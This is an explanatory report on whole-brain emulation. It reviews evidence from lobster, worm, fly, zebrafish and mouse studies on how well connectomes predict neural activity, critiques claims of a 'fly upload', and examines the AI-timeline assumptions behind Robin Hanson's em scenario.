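Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precisely a real circuit's values need to be set. They chose a small group of neurons that controls part of a lobster's stomach, because it produces a regular rhythm in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Their simplified model had three neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron, with different mixtures of ion channels, and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to the strongest that would make any difference. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 combinations.

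About 20 percent of the 20 million simulated circuits fired in the right order. Only 452,516, or 2.2 percent of the total, also fell within ranges based on recordings of 99 real lobsters for 15 measurements of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst. All the circuits had the same wiring diagram, except those where a synapse's strength was zero, so the diagram alone would have been a poor guide to what any of them did. Some circuits also had identical synapse strengths but produced completely different rhythms because their neurons had different ion channels.

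The successful circuits also differed widely from one another. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the tested range. Two circuits produced almost the same rhythm even though every value the researchers compared differed between them by at least a factor of three.

This helps emulation, because a model may not need exactly the right values to behave normally. But a model with the wrong values can also match an animal's recorded activity, and the errors may appear only when conditions change. Marder (2018) reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that many of the important values vary two- to sixfold between animals in experiments on living crustaceans. Her group exposed crabs' circuits to changes in temperature, acidity and potassium. All the circuits kept working well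 through large changes, but extreme changes made their rhythm break down and revealed the differences between animals. An emulation fitted only to ordinary behaviour might likewise fail under unusual conditions, such as a fever.

The 2004 result depends on models, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can settle how real ones are built. Marder's measurements partly answer that objection because they come from animals. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) studied the same circuit and found that the model's rhythm survives changes to its synapses better than changes to its ion channels. This weakens the case for relying on a connectome, which shows synapses far better than channels. However, the rhythm comes largely from a pacemaker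 neuron that bursts by itself, so synapses may matter more in the cortex.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked how many recordings it would take to remove this ambiguity. They used an artificial network, the "teacher", to stand in for a brain, and trained a "student" that had the same wiring but didn't start with the teacher's neuron and synapse properties. When trained only to perform the teacher's task, the student often did so with different internal activity. When also trained to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it could predict the activity of the rest. The number of recordings needed depended more on how complex the teacher's activity was than on how many neurons the teacher had.

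Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. That may not rule out emulation if recording a sample of neurons is enough. But Beiran and Litwin-Kumar gave their student network the right kind of equations as well as the complete wiring. Researchers have a complete map of the worm's synapses but still don't know which equations would reproduce its activity.

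### Comparing the worm's wiring with its signals

Randi and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far between a connectome and the signals that travel through it. They engineered worms whose neurons responded to a pulse of light and glowed when active. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm, and watched the others. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

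In 1,310 of the pairs, or 6 percent, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The wiring partly predicted this, since neurons joined directly by a synapse were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some neurons responded strongly to others that had almost no route to them through the wiring.

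A signal can take many indirect routes, so the team also built a simulation from the connectome that allowed for all of them. They took the connection strengths from the anatomy and estimated from gene activity which connections were excitatory. The simulation predicted the measured responses less accurately than guessing the average response for every pair would have. When the team instead chose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measured responses, without adding any connections, the agreement improved but was still poor.

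Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. The team repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better, though still not well. In 53 pairs, the second neuron responded in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs are good candidates for communication entirely outside the wiring. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second, although researchers usually consider such chemicals slow.

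The experiment is limited because the engineered worms crawled at about an eighth of the normal speed and the team held them still during the recordings. The simulation also relied on assumed time constants and other values, so some of its failure may come from those assumptions rather than from the connectome. That is still a problem for emulation, because anyone who starts from a connectome has to make similar assumptions. But the measured responses were probably not just an artefact of the stimulation, because they predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring did.

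### Signals outside the wiring

Many of the chemicals that neurons release outside synapses are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the tissue until they reach a matching receptor. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps where these signals could go. It combines laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors with data on the genes active in each neuron and anatomy from electron microscopy. Two neurons count as connected if one makes a peptide, the other has a receptor sensitive to it, and both have branches in the same bundle of nerves.

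By this definition, 34 percent of possible peptide connections exist, compared with 2.5 percent for synapses. If peptides can also travel between bundles in the same part of the body, which the team thinks some do, the figure rises to 44 percent. The 1,522 pairs of neurons with both kinds of connection make up about two thirds of the pairs joined by synapses, but no more than 5 percent of those joined by peptides. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses and would look isolated on most wiring diagrams, yet they exchange peptide signals with much of the nervous system.

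These signals are possible but have not been observed, and many may be weak or rare. The map used 92 combinations of peptide and receptor, but the worm has about 150 genes for known or likely peptide receptors, so the map is probably missing other connections. Humans have a similar number of these genes. Randi and colleagues suggest that peptide signals may be slower, weaker or more local in a mammal's much larger brain, which would make wiring diagrams less useful for the worm than for mammals.

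Modellers can't safely fill the gap with data from a similar animal. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* compared *C. elegans* with closely related worms and found the same types of neuron, but significant differences in which types made particular peptides and receptors.

### From milliseconds to weeks

An emulation has to get changes right on very different timescales.

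| Timescale | What changes | What a scan shows of it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltage rises and the neuron fires | The shape of the branches that carry the signal |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | A synapse becomes briefly stronger or weaker with use | The packets of transmitter present when the tissue was preserved |
| Seconds to hours | Neuromodulators alter how neurons respond | Some of the packets that hold them, but not which chemical is inside |
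| Minutes to hours, sometimes much longer | Learning strengthens or weakens synapses | The size of each synapse at the end |
| Days to weeks | Synapses grow and disappear | The synapses that existed at the end |

Neuroscientists understand the first row best. Since the 1950s, they have had good equations for how a neuron fires, and the main difficulty is finding the right values for each cell. Further down the table, the changes depend on longer chains of chemical reactions, including those that make new proteins, and researchers are less sure which equations to use.

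An emulation can work over short timescales but fail over long ones. At the Oxfordshire workshop organised by the Foresight Institute, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome drew a related distinction between memories formed before an upload and those formed after it. The older memories may be largely present in the scanned structure, but the emulation would also need the brain's rules of plasticity to form new ones.

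### Why plasticity rules are the hardest to measure

One well-known plasticity rule depends on timing. If the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, the synapse gets stronger, and if it fires just after, the synapse gets weaker. In its simplest form, the change in strength is:

Δw = A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ · e^(Δt/τ₋) when Δt < 0

Here Δt is the time from the sending neuron's pulse to the receiving neuron's. A₊ and A₋ set the size of the changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how close together the pulses have to be to cause them. All four constants can differ between types of synapse, and neuromodulators can alter them.

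To find these constants, a researcher needs a synapse's strength before and after a known pattern of activity. A scan gives at most one strength, w, at the moment the tissue was preserved. It doesn't show the strength a day earlier or what the two neurons did in between, so a great many rules and histories could have produced the same synapse. The researcher can't scan the brain again after more learning, because high-resolution imaging destroys the tissue.

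Comparing scans of a trained and an untrained animal reveals only a little about how learning changes synapses. Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses, so a difference between two scans may have nothing to do with the training. Microscopes can follow some synapses in a living animal for weeks, but only in small regions and in much less detail. Researchers can also stimulate neurons in a dish or a slice of tissue and directly measure how their synapses change. Most rules for how the timing of neural activity changes a synapse come from such experiments. The experiments use regular, artificial patterns of pulses, so the rules may not hold for the irregular activity of a living brain.

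Small errors in a plasticity rule can also compound. If a synapse strengthened by 1 percent too much every day and nothing corrected it, it would be about 38 times too strong after a year. Brains have ways of limiting such growth, which an emulation would also have to reproduce. At the workshop, Randall Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation listed the control of cumulative errors among the things that brain emulation has to get right.

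### What counts as a minimal emulation

Since nobody knows which of these details are necessary, a definition of emulation has to draw the line somewhere. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their survey, give these minimum criteria:

- The model covers approximately all the neurons in the brain.
- An accurate connectome, down to the level of synapses, constrains its wiring.
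- It includes a diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least as detailed as point neurons.
- It runs on the timescale of neurons' individual pulses.

The summary defines a whole brain as at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume, while the full survey requires 90 percent of the neurons. Both are demanding standards for wiring. But the list sets no minimum for plasticity or neuromodulation, although the survey has a separate scale for each, so a model whose synapses never change could qualify as an emulation.

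An emulation with fixed synapses is a reasonable first target for a research field that needs an achievable one, but it might not be strong AI. An emulated engineer might recall her training and answer a question about it, then lose track of the conversation as soon as her neural activity changed, like a patient with severe amnesia. Language models also usually run with fixed weights, but they have access to a long text while they run. The engineer could read her own notes, but only as fast as a person who had forgotten writing them.

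### Glia and molecular detail

Brains also contain glia, cells that don't fire pulses as neurons do. Neuroscientists long saw them mainly as support for neurons. Renaud Jolivet of Maastricht University told the 2023 workshop that other speakers had overlooked glia, which make up 80 percent of the cells in the cortex. He thinks glia contribute to the brain's computation, and noted that researchers lack models of how they do it.

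Kyllmann and Keesey agree that glia do much more than support neurons. Astrocytes, a common type of glia, exchange signals with neurons and regulate synaptic transmission and plasticity. An emulation still might not need to include every astrocyte. If their effects on a synapse are fairly regular, modellers could build those effects into the equations for the synapse. This would probably fail if an astrocyte's response depends on its recent history or on what happens at thousands of other synapses.

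Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts disagree on whether copying each neuron and its connections is enough, or whether an emulation has to track individual molecules and even their changing shapes. They regard this as a question for experiments. The lobster circuits give some support to the less detailed approach, because many mixtures of ion channels produced the same rhythm. But a model that left out the worm's peptides would miss signals that act within a second, which supports including more detail.

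Recording too little detail could be hard to correct later. A modeller can add an equation to a program at any time, but if the laboratory didn't label a particular receptor when it prepared the brain, it may have no way to find out where that receptor was.

### The case for inferring function from structure

Optimists reply that a neuron's behaviour has physical causes, so it should be predictable from a scan that records enough information. They don't expect an ordinary connectome to record enough, so they want to add molecular labels showing which receptors, channels and cell types are present, then learn from smaller animals how these features determine activity.

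The most promising method is expansion microscopy. Technicians infuse the preserved tissue with a gel that swells in water, moving the tissue's parts far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. Fluorescent antibodies then mark particular proteins. Researchers have reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex, fine enough to trace neurons densely, while keeping the protein labels. David Dalrymple told the 2023 workshop that this approach might reveal the receptors at synapses. He listed electron microscopy with standard stains among the methods he did not expect to work.

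Some predictions from wiring alone have already succeeded. Kyllmann and Keesey describe the fly's Dm3 neurons, which anatomists had divided into two types. The connectome revealed a third, and each type runs along a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. Researchers predicted from the neurons' connections that they help the fly see shapes, and later recordings confirmed it. In another case, two types of neuron had mirror-image connections that looked like a switch between two visual pathways. The wiring also suggested that aggression would affect the switch, and experiments confirmed this.

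These impressive results concern what a circuit is for, but building an emulation also requires knowing how strongly and how fast each neuron responds. A review will also naturally describe the predictions that worked without counting those that failed.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits and trained it to detect motion. The model predicted the responses of many individual neurons without training on any recordings. The method works best when each neuron connects to few others, as is usual in brains. It also needs a known task, which is much easier to specify for motion detection than for most of the cortex. Lappalainen and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't account for the roles of neuromodulation and electrical synapses.

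In 2023 McIntyre made the much more ambitious suggestion that uploading a human might be possible within five years. Transformers, the networks behind language models, had learned the structure of human language, and he thought they could also learn the "structural language" of the brain. But language models learn from trillions of words, whereas a network that predicts brain activity from structure would need data from brains in which researchers had measured both. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such data as exceptionally rare.

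### What would test it

A good test would use an animal small enough for researchers to measure nearly everything, such as a fish larva or a fly. They would record its brain, stimulate its neurons one at a time, then scan the same animal with molecular labels. They would learn how structure relates to activity in some animals, then try to predict the responses of others from their scans alone. The predictions should beat those of a model with the wiring but no labels and those of a model of the average animal, because otherwise the scan has added nothing about the individual.

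The stimulation matters because many different models can fit passive recordings. *the state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, the survey team's announcement of their findings, calls for testing models on behaviour and responses to interference as well as ordinary activity. Modellers have begun to do this with the worm. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates simulated neurons one by one and compares the results with the map from Randi and colleagues.

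The same experiment could help settle the disputes over glia and molecules. Researchers could remove one kind of information at a time, such as data on peptides or astrocytes, and see whether the predictions got worse. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says scientists must learn which structures are essential before trying to emulate mammals. Even then, a relationship learned from flies might not hold in a mouse. Researchers could check it against recordings from a sample of the mouse's neurons, and Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result would be most useful for this check.

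Plasticity would need a separate test, since nobody can scan the same animal before and after it learns. Researchers could scan a group of untrained flies, teach their emulations to avoid a smell, and train the flies' living siblings the same way. If the emulations learned and forgot at about the same rate as the siblings, the emulations' plasticity rules would probably be roughly right over that period. Checking rules that govern changes over weeks would require weeks of simulated life, and many animals because siblings differ.

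## How well do simulations built from mapped brains work?

Researchers have built simulations from the wiring of a worm and a fly. The best reproduce a few innate behaviours, such as crawling towards food or extending the mouthparts in response to sugar. None covers an animal's full range of behaviour, and learning is almost entirely missing. The models' scores are also hard to compare, because some measure how well a model fits the data used to build it, while others come from new experiments that could have proved the model wrong.

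### The worm

The 1986 wiring diagram of *C. elegans* combined microscope sections from several worms, so it doesn't describe any single worm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections.

One of the most advanced worm models is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel. Its developers checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from living cells and set the values for the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. The neurons drive 96 muscles in a soft virtual body, and the body sends sensory signals back to them. The older OpenWorm simulation sent signals only from the neurons to the body.

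The wiring diagram didn't supply the strengths of the synapses, so the developers adjusted them until the model's neurons became active together in much the same pattern as real ones. For each pair of neurons, they compared the correlation in the model with the correlation in recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, which means the typical error was about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The fit is moderately good, but it isn't a prediction, because the developers had tuned the synapses to reproduce this kind of activity.

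The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. When the developers removed the synapses, the electrical junctions or the neurons' branches, its coordinated activity broke down and it had trouble moving forward. This shows that the model needs connections, but only a test with different wiring could show that it needs the real worm's particular wiring. Zigzagging is the only behaviour the model has reproduced, and nobody has reported it learning anything, whereas living worms learn to approach smells they have encountered with food.

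Modellers also lack recordings of the worm's whole nervous system, because its body twists and microscopes can capture only about half the neurons at once, mostly in the head. One of the larger datasets covers about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving worms, each recorded for 16 minutes at 1.7 images a second.

Some researchers train a network to predict the recordings directly, without modeling the biology. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues pooled data from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Their errors shrank steadily as they added data. If that trend continued, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

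### How the fly model turns wiring into activity

The best evidence that wiring can predict behaviour comes from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons from the brain of one adult female, joined by about 50 million synapses. Some later accounts give the number of neurons as 140,000, the usual figure for the whole brain.

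Every neuron in the model follows the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has recently received. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage drifts back to rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the g of each neuron it connects to changes by:

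w = ± n × 0.275 millivolts

The number n is the count of synapses joining the two neurons, taken from the wiring diagram. The sign depends on the chemical the first neuron releases, which software had predicted from the microscope images. Neurons that release acetylcholine excite their partners, and those that release GABA or glutamate inhibit them. With these values, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a pulse at once.

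Shiu's team tuned only the value of 0.275 and took the others from earlier studies. They chose 0.275 so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis (the fly's extendable mouthparts), fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. The model's neurons stay silent until the modeller stimulates some of them. The model can't learn, because its synapses never change.

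### What it predicted about feeding and grooming

A hungry fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar. The researchers had tuned their model to reproduce this response, so they tested whether it depended on the real wiring. They randomly shuffled the connection strengths and stimulated the sugar neurons again. MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, fired every time with the true strengths but in only one of 100 shuffled versions. Tuning the model on the true wiring gave that wiring an advantage, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

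They then compared the model's predictions with experiments on living flies. Many of these experiments used optogenetics, in which researchers engineer chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off.

| What the model had to predict | Correct |
|---|---|
| That ten cell types known to take part in feeding respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| That switching on each of those ten activates MN9 | 8 of 10 |
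| That MN9's firing drops by over 20% without each of the five types that feeding on sugar requires | 3 of 5 |
| Which of 106 cell types lift the proboscis when switched on | 101 of 106 |
| Which of 11 cell types weaken the response to water when silenced | 9 of 11 |

Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct, or 84 percent without the test of 106 cell types. That test was easy to score well on because only 14 of the types lifted the proboscis, so a model that always predicted no movement would have been right 87 percent of the time. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since ten of the 11 types it predicted would lift the proboscis did so.

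The silencing experiments tested which neurons were necessary for a response. In the model, the team silenced the 200 neurons that responded most to sugar, one at a time, and measured how much MN9's firing fell. They did the same for water, then silenced some of the neurons in living flies. Five of the six neuron types that the model predicted were necessary for the response to water weakened it when silenced, and four of the five predicted to be unnecessary did not.

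Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. Experiments confirmed that switching them on made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar. As the model predicted, switching them on did not stop the response to strong sugar, while switching on bitter-sensing neurons stopped it completely.

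Grooming was a separate test because the team had not tuned any part of the model for it. In the simulation, they stimulated 147 neurons that detect movement of the antennae, and activity spread to all four cell types already known to control antennal grooming. Two groups of antennal neurons connect directly to one of these cell types, aBN1. The model predicted that only one group would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings confirmed this. Someone looking only at the connections would probably have expected both to do so, since the groups make 103 and 78 synapses onto aBN1.

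Phantom neurons trigger feeding in real flies, apparently by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but they have no effect in the model because the neuron they inhibit is already silent there. The model also failed to reproduce the importance of Usnea neurons, which seem to depend on neuropeptides.

### Eon's fly in a virtual body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected his brain model to a simulated body. In the company's video, a virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats.

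Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced the virtual embodied fly as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". That figure matches the score of the 2024 model, which had no body. *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, on the site Human Progress, reports 95 percent for the 2024 model, which matches that model's score on the 106 cell types. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, came out two days after the announcement and gives no accuracy score for the embodied fly.

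The technical account is much more cautious, and it makes clear which parts of the behaviour came from the wiring.

| Behaviour | What the brain model contributed | What people added |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Forward speed, read from a neuron called oDN1 | Controllers trained to imitate real flies, which move the legs |
| Steering | Turning signals, read from two types of neuron | A hand-chosen rule for how sharply the signals turn the body |
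| Grooming | The path from touch neurons in the antennae to neurons that command grooming | A rule that virtual dust activates the touch neurons, and a controller for the leg movements |
| Feeding | The path from taste neurons to MN9 | A rule that contact with food activates the taste neurons |
| Vision | Almost no effect on behaviour so far | A separate model of the visual system, trained to detect motion |

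The brain model and the body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. More than a thousand descending neurons carry commands out of a real fly's brain, but Eon used only a handful. The company compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The wiring influenced when the simulated fly turned, groomed or ate, but the controllers produced the detailed movements.

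Other neuroscientists thought the announcement claimed too much. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter, in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. *The digital sphinx*, a preprint from Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington, made a similar point. The group attached the worm's connectome to a fly's body and kept the worm network fixed. They then trained a second network to translate the worm network's activity into leg movements, and the fly body walked.

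It's unclear how closely the sphinx resembles Eon's method. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, while Eon Systems says its team trained the controllers by imitation and chose the links between brain and body by hand. A trained translator can make up for a meaningless brain model much more easily than a hand-chosen link to one particular neuron can. On either account, the fly's ability to walk is not evidence about its wiring. Shiu accepted that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

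The journal eLife published reviews of *The digital sphinx* that criticised both sides. Eon had released no paper or code, so nobody could check its fly properly. But Brunton's group hadn't tried replacing the worm's wiring with a random network, which would have shown whether the wiring contributed anything. Worm circuits produce rhythms for crawling, which the trained network might have used for walking.

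Eon could run the same control by shuffling its fly's wiring and checking whether the fly still finds the food. Shiu's team ran this control in 2024, but only for the path from sugar to MN9.

### The male fly map

Eon had to read commands from the brain because the wiring diagram it used stops at the neck. The neurons that move a fly's legs and wings are in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Rachel Wilson of Harvard compared the earlier maps to "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*. She worked on a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that includes connections to the body.

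A map of the male fly's whole central nervous system followed in September, when Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. The brain and nerve cord come from the same animal, with the neck between them intact, so researchers can follow a signal from end to end (MRC LMB, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*).

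Programmers soon used the map to control characters in Minecraft, Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. A connectome is easy to copy once somebody has made it. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a version that leaves out the weakest connections and is about 23 megabytes.

These demos are mostly poor evidence about flies. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for their source code and concluded that most of the ones he could check don't show a full loop from sensing to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. It made little use of what it saw.

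A more careful hobby project, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), does close the loop. It runs all the neurons on the male map using Shiu's parameters and takes visual input from a webcam. The activity of the leg motor neurons controls a small walking machine, whose motion sensors feed back into the fly's sense of balance. The simulation runs faster than real time on a graphics card. But the motor neurons set only the speeds of the machine's left and right sides, and its linkages turn those speeds into steps. To use the project as evidence about the wiring, somebody would have to compare the machine's turns with those of a real fly in the same surroundings, then repeat the comparison with the wiring shuffled.

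### The zebrafish

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can record most of the brain at once. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old larva for about two hours. They held its head still, left its tail free to make swimming movements, and showed it moving patterns, flashes and other images. In the benchmark, a model predicts the next half minute of every neuron's activity from either the last few seconds or the last few minutes.

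The score at each step h into the future is the mean absolute error:

E(h) = (1 / NM) × Σ |predicted activity − recorded activity|

N is the number of neurons and M is the number of starting times tested. For testing, the team held out a fifth of the data from eight kinds of visual scene and all the data from a ninth. They set simple baselines, such as assuming that each neuron's activity would stay at its recent average. Most trained models beat these baselines, but the team saw plenty of room for improvement.

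The best model overall worked directly on the three-dimensional video of the brain instead of a separate activity trace for each neuron. Its advantage was clearest when its input was only a few seconds of past activity. Training it first on data from two other fish didn't improve it.

None of these models uses the fish's wiring, so ZAPBench doesn't yet test whether a map helps. The team sliced and imaged the same fish's brain after recording its activity, so a complete map would let modellers test whether adding the wiring improves predictions for that fish. Specialists were still correcting the traced neurons when the benchmark appeared. In their September 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the finished connectome in about a year. Janelia still lists the larval zebrafish among the wiring diagrams its groups are working to produce.

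So far, the zebrafish models that use mapped wiring cover only part of the brain. Vishwanathan and colleagues built one in 2024 from about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem, including the circuit that holds the eyes in position after they move. Its simulated neurons responded to eye position in much the same way as neurons recorded in 20 other fish. The model is simple and its connections are fixed, so it can't learn.

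### The mouse and human samples

The largest mouse sample with densely traced wiring is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain's volume, and people have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of its neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the mouse brain. The largest human sample, from the temporal cortex, is also about a cubic millimetre, but the whole human brain is about 1.4 million times as large. Roughly 16,000 cells have been identified in the human sample, but people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons.

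Researchers can't use samples this small to run the kind of test that worked in the fly, where they could follow a signal from taste neurons to a muscle. Much of the input to the sampled neurons comes from cells outside the block. Models of larger areas therefore use algorithms to fill in the wiring, and the human-scale simulation from Fudan University connected neighbouring neurons at random. Zanichelli and colleagues regard work on both species as proof of concept. Neither species has a behavioural score to compare with the fly's.

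Recording is likely to remain further behind than mapping, because preserved tissue can sit under a microscope for years and a living brain can't.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Most recorded at once, neuron by neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | Whole nervous system | About 50% of neurons |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain and nerve cord | Roughly the top third of the brain |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, with corrections under way | About 80% of neurons |
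| Mouse | 0.2% of the brain | About 1% of neurons |
| Human | 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny local samples, in patients |

Even the zebrafish figure overstates how fully the brain's activity is recorded. The microscope captures the brain only about once a second, and it detects calcium, which rises when a neuron fires but changes too slowly to show each pulse. Faster methods can follow individual pulses in a quarter to a third of the larva's neurons, but this work is at an early stage and has data from only one fish. Imaging the fly's brain is difficult because air-filled breathing tubes scatter the light and many neurons are only a few thousandths of a millimetre across.

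### Reflexes, memories and individual animals

Andregg sees the fly simulation's success as a sign that the wiring itself contains a lot of information. Shiu's results support this view for reflexes. With only a very crude model of a neuron and one tuned parameter, the team's simulation predicted which neurons trigger feeding, and shuffling the connections made the predictions fail.

That seems to conflict with the worm results, in which wiring predicted the measured signals between neurons very poorly. Much of the difference may come from what each team tested. Shiu's team mostly asked whether a neuron would fire or a muscle would move, and warned that the model's exact firing rates were unlikely to be accurate. Randi and colleagues measured how strongly the worm's neurons responded to each other, which depends more on the details missing from a map. Shiu's team also chose fly circuits with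 clear inputs and outputs, and expects its method to do worse where neuromodulators are important. An emulation would need to get those circuits right too.

Memory is a harder test, and nobody has tried it with these models. Feeding and antennal grooming are innate, so a model can reproduce them without containing anything the fly learned. A male fly remembers being rejected by a female and courts differently afterward. A map of his brain might preserve some trace of that memory in the sizes or numbers of his synapses, but nobody has read such a memory from a map and shown its effect in a simulation.

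The models also provide no evidence about whether a simulation can reproduce an individual's personality, since researchers tested them against other animals of the same species. Shiu's model came from one female fly's brain, but the experiments used different flies. If the model had copied a trait peculiar to her, researchers would have counted it as an error or missed it.

Researchers could test whether simulations reproduce the habits of individual flies. Even genetically identical flies can differ in whether they prefer to turn left or right, and the preference lasts for days. Researchers could measure this preference in a group of flies, map each brain, and check whether each simulation turns the same way as the original fly. They would need many maps to rule out luck, and correcting the map that Shiu used took 33 person-years of work.

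## What does Robin Hanson's emulation scenario assume about AI?

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes a world where brain emulation arrives before any other kind of strong AI. He calls an emulated person an "em". Employers can copy an em and put the copies to work, and most of the book is about what this would do to wages, cities, families and law. Nearly all of this analysis depends on other AI staying too weak, or too expensive, to do the ems' jobs.

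Hanson wasn't sure that his emulation scenario would happen. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), he expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 percent overall. If the analysis isn't useful when the assumptions fail, those figures imply that he gave the assumptions roughly a one in three chance.

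### Why Hanson expected ems first

In a talk with the same title as his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that brain emulations, or ems, require cheap, fast parallel computers, detailed scans of particular brains, and good models of each kind of brain cell. He thought all three might be ready within about a century.

Hanson compares emulation to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer could study the old program and write a new one that does the same job. Or she could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program without understanding it. Similarly, people could run a mind on a computer without a theory of intelligence. The comparison makes brain emulation seem a little easier than it is, because an emulator's programmer can usually look up what each instruction on the old machine does, while neuroscientists have no such manual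 for neurons, even in the worm *C. elegans*.

Hanson considers two other routes to human-level machines. Researchers might discover a grand theory that makes everything easier, which he doubts. Or they might keep improving software bit by bit, as they have for about 70 years. To estimate how long that would take, he asked researchers who had spent at least 20 years in AI how far their own subfield had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human ability. They typically said 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. If a field covers a fraction p of the distance in n years and continues at the same speed, the time remaining is:

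T = n / p − n

With n = 20, an answer of 10 percent implies 180 more years, and 5 percent implies 380. Hanson describes this as two to four centuries, so ems would arrive first even if they took a hundred years.

### How much the survey can support

Hanson collected the answers from about 15 experts in informal conversations between 2012 and 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page that the research group kept updating, lists the experts by name and subfield. Their answers range from less than 0.5 percent, for AI that can explain itself to people, to more than 100 percent, for constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that satisfies a set of rules). Of the nine who also said whether progress was speeding up, four said it was, three saw no change and two thought it was slowing down, which is weaker support for steady progress than Hanson's summary suggests.

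AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) uses the answers to estimate when human-level AI (HLAI) will arrive, and the median is 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5 percent in 2012 would give this figure, since 5 percent in 20 years implies 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another eight by 2020. AI Impacts then applied the same method to its own larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers.

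| Who answered | Number of answers | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

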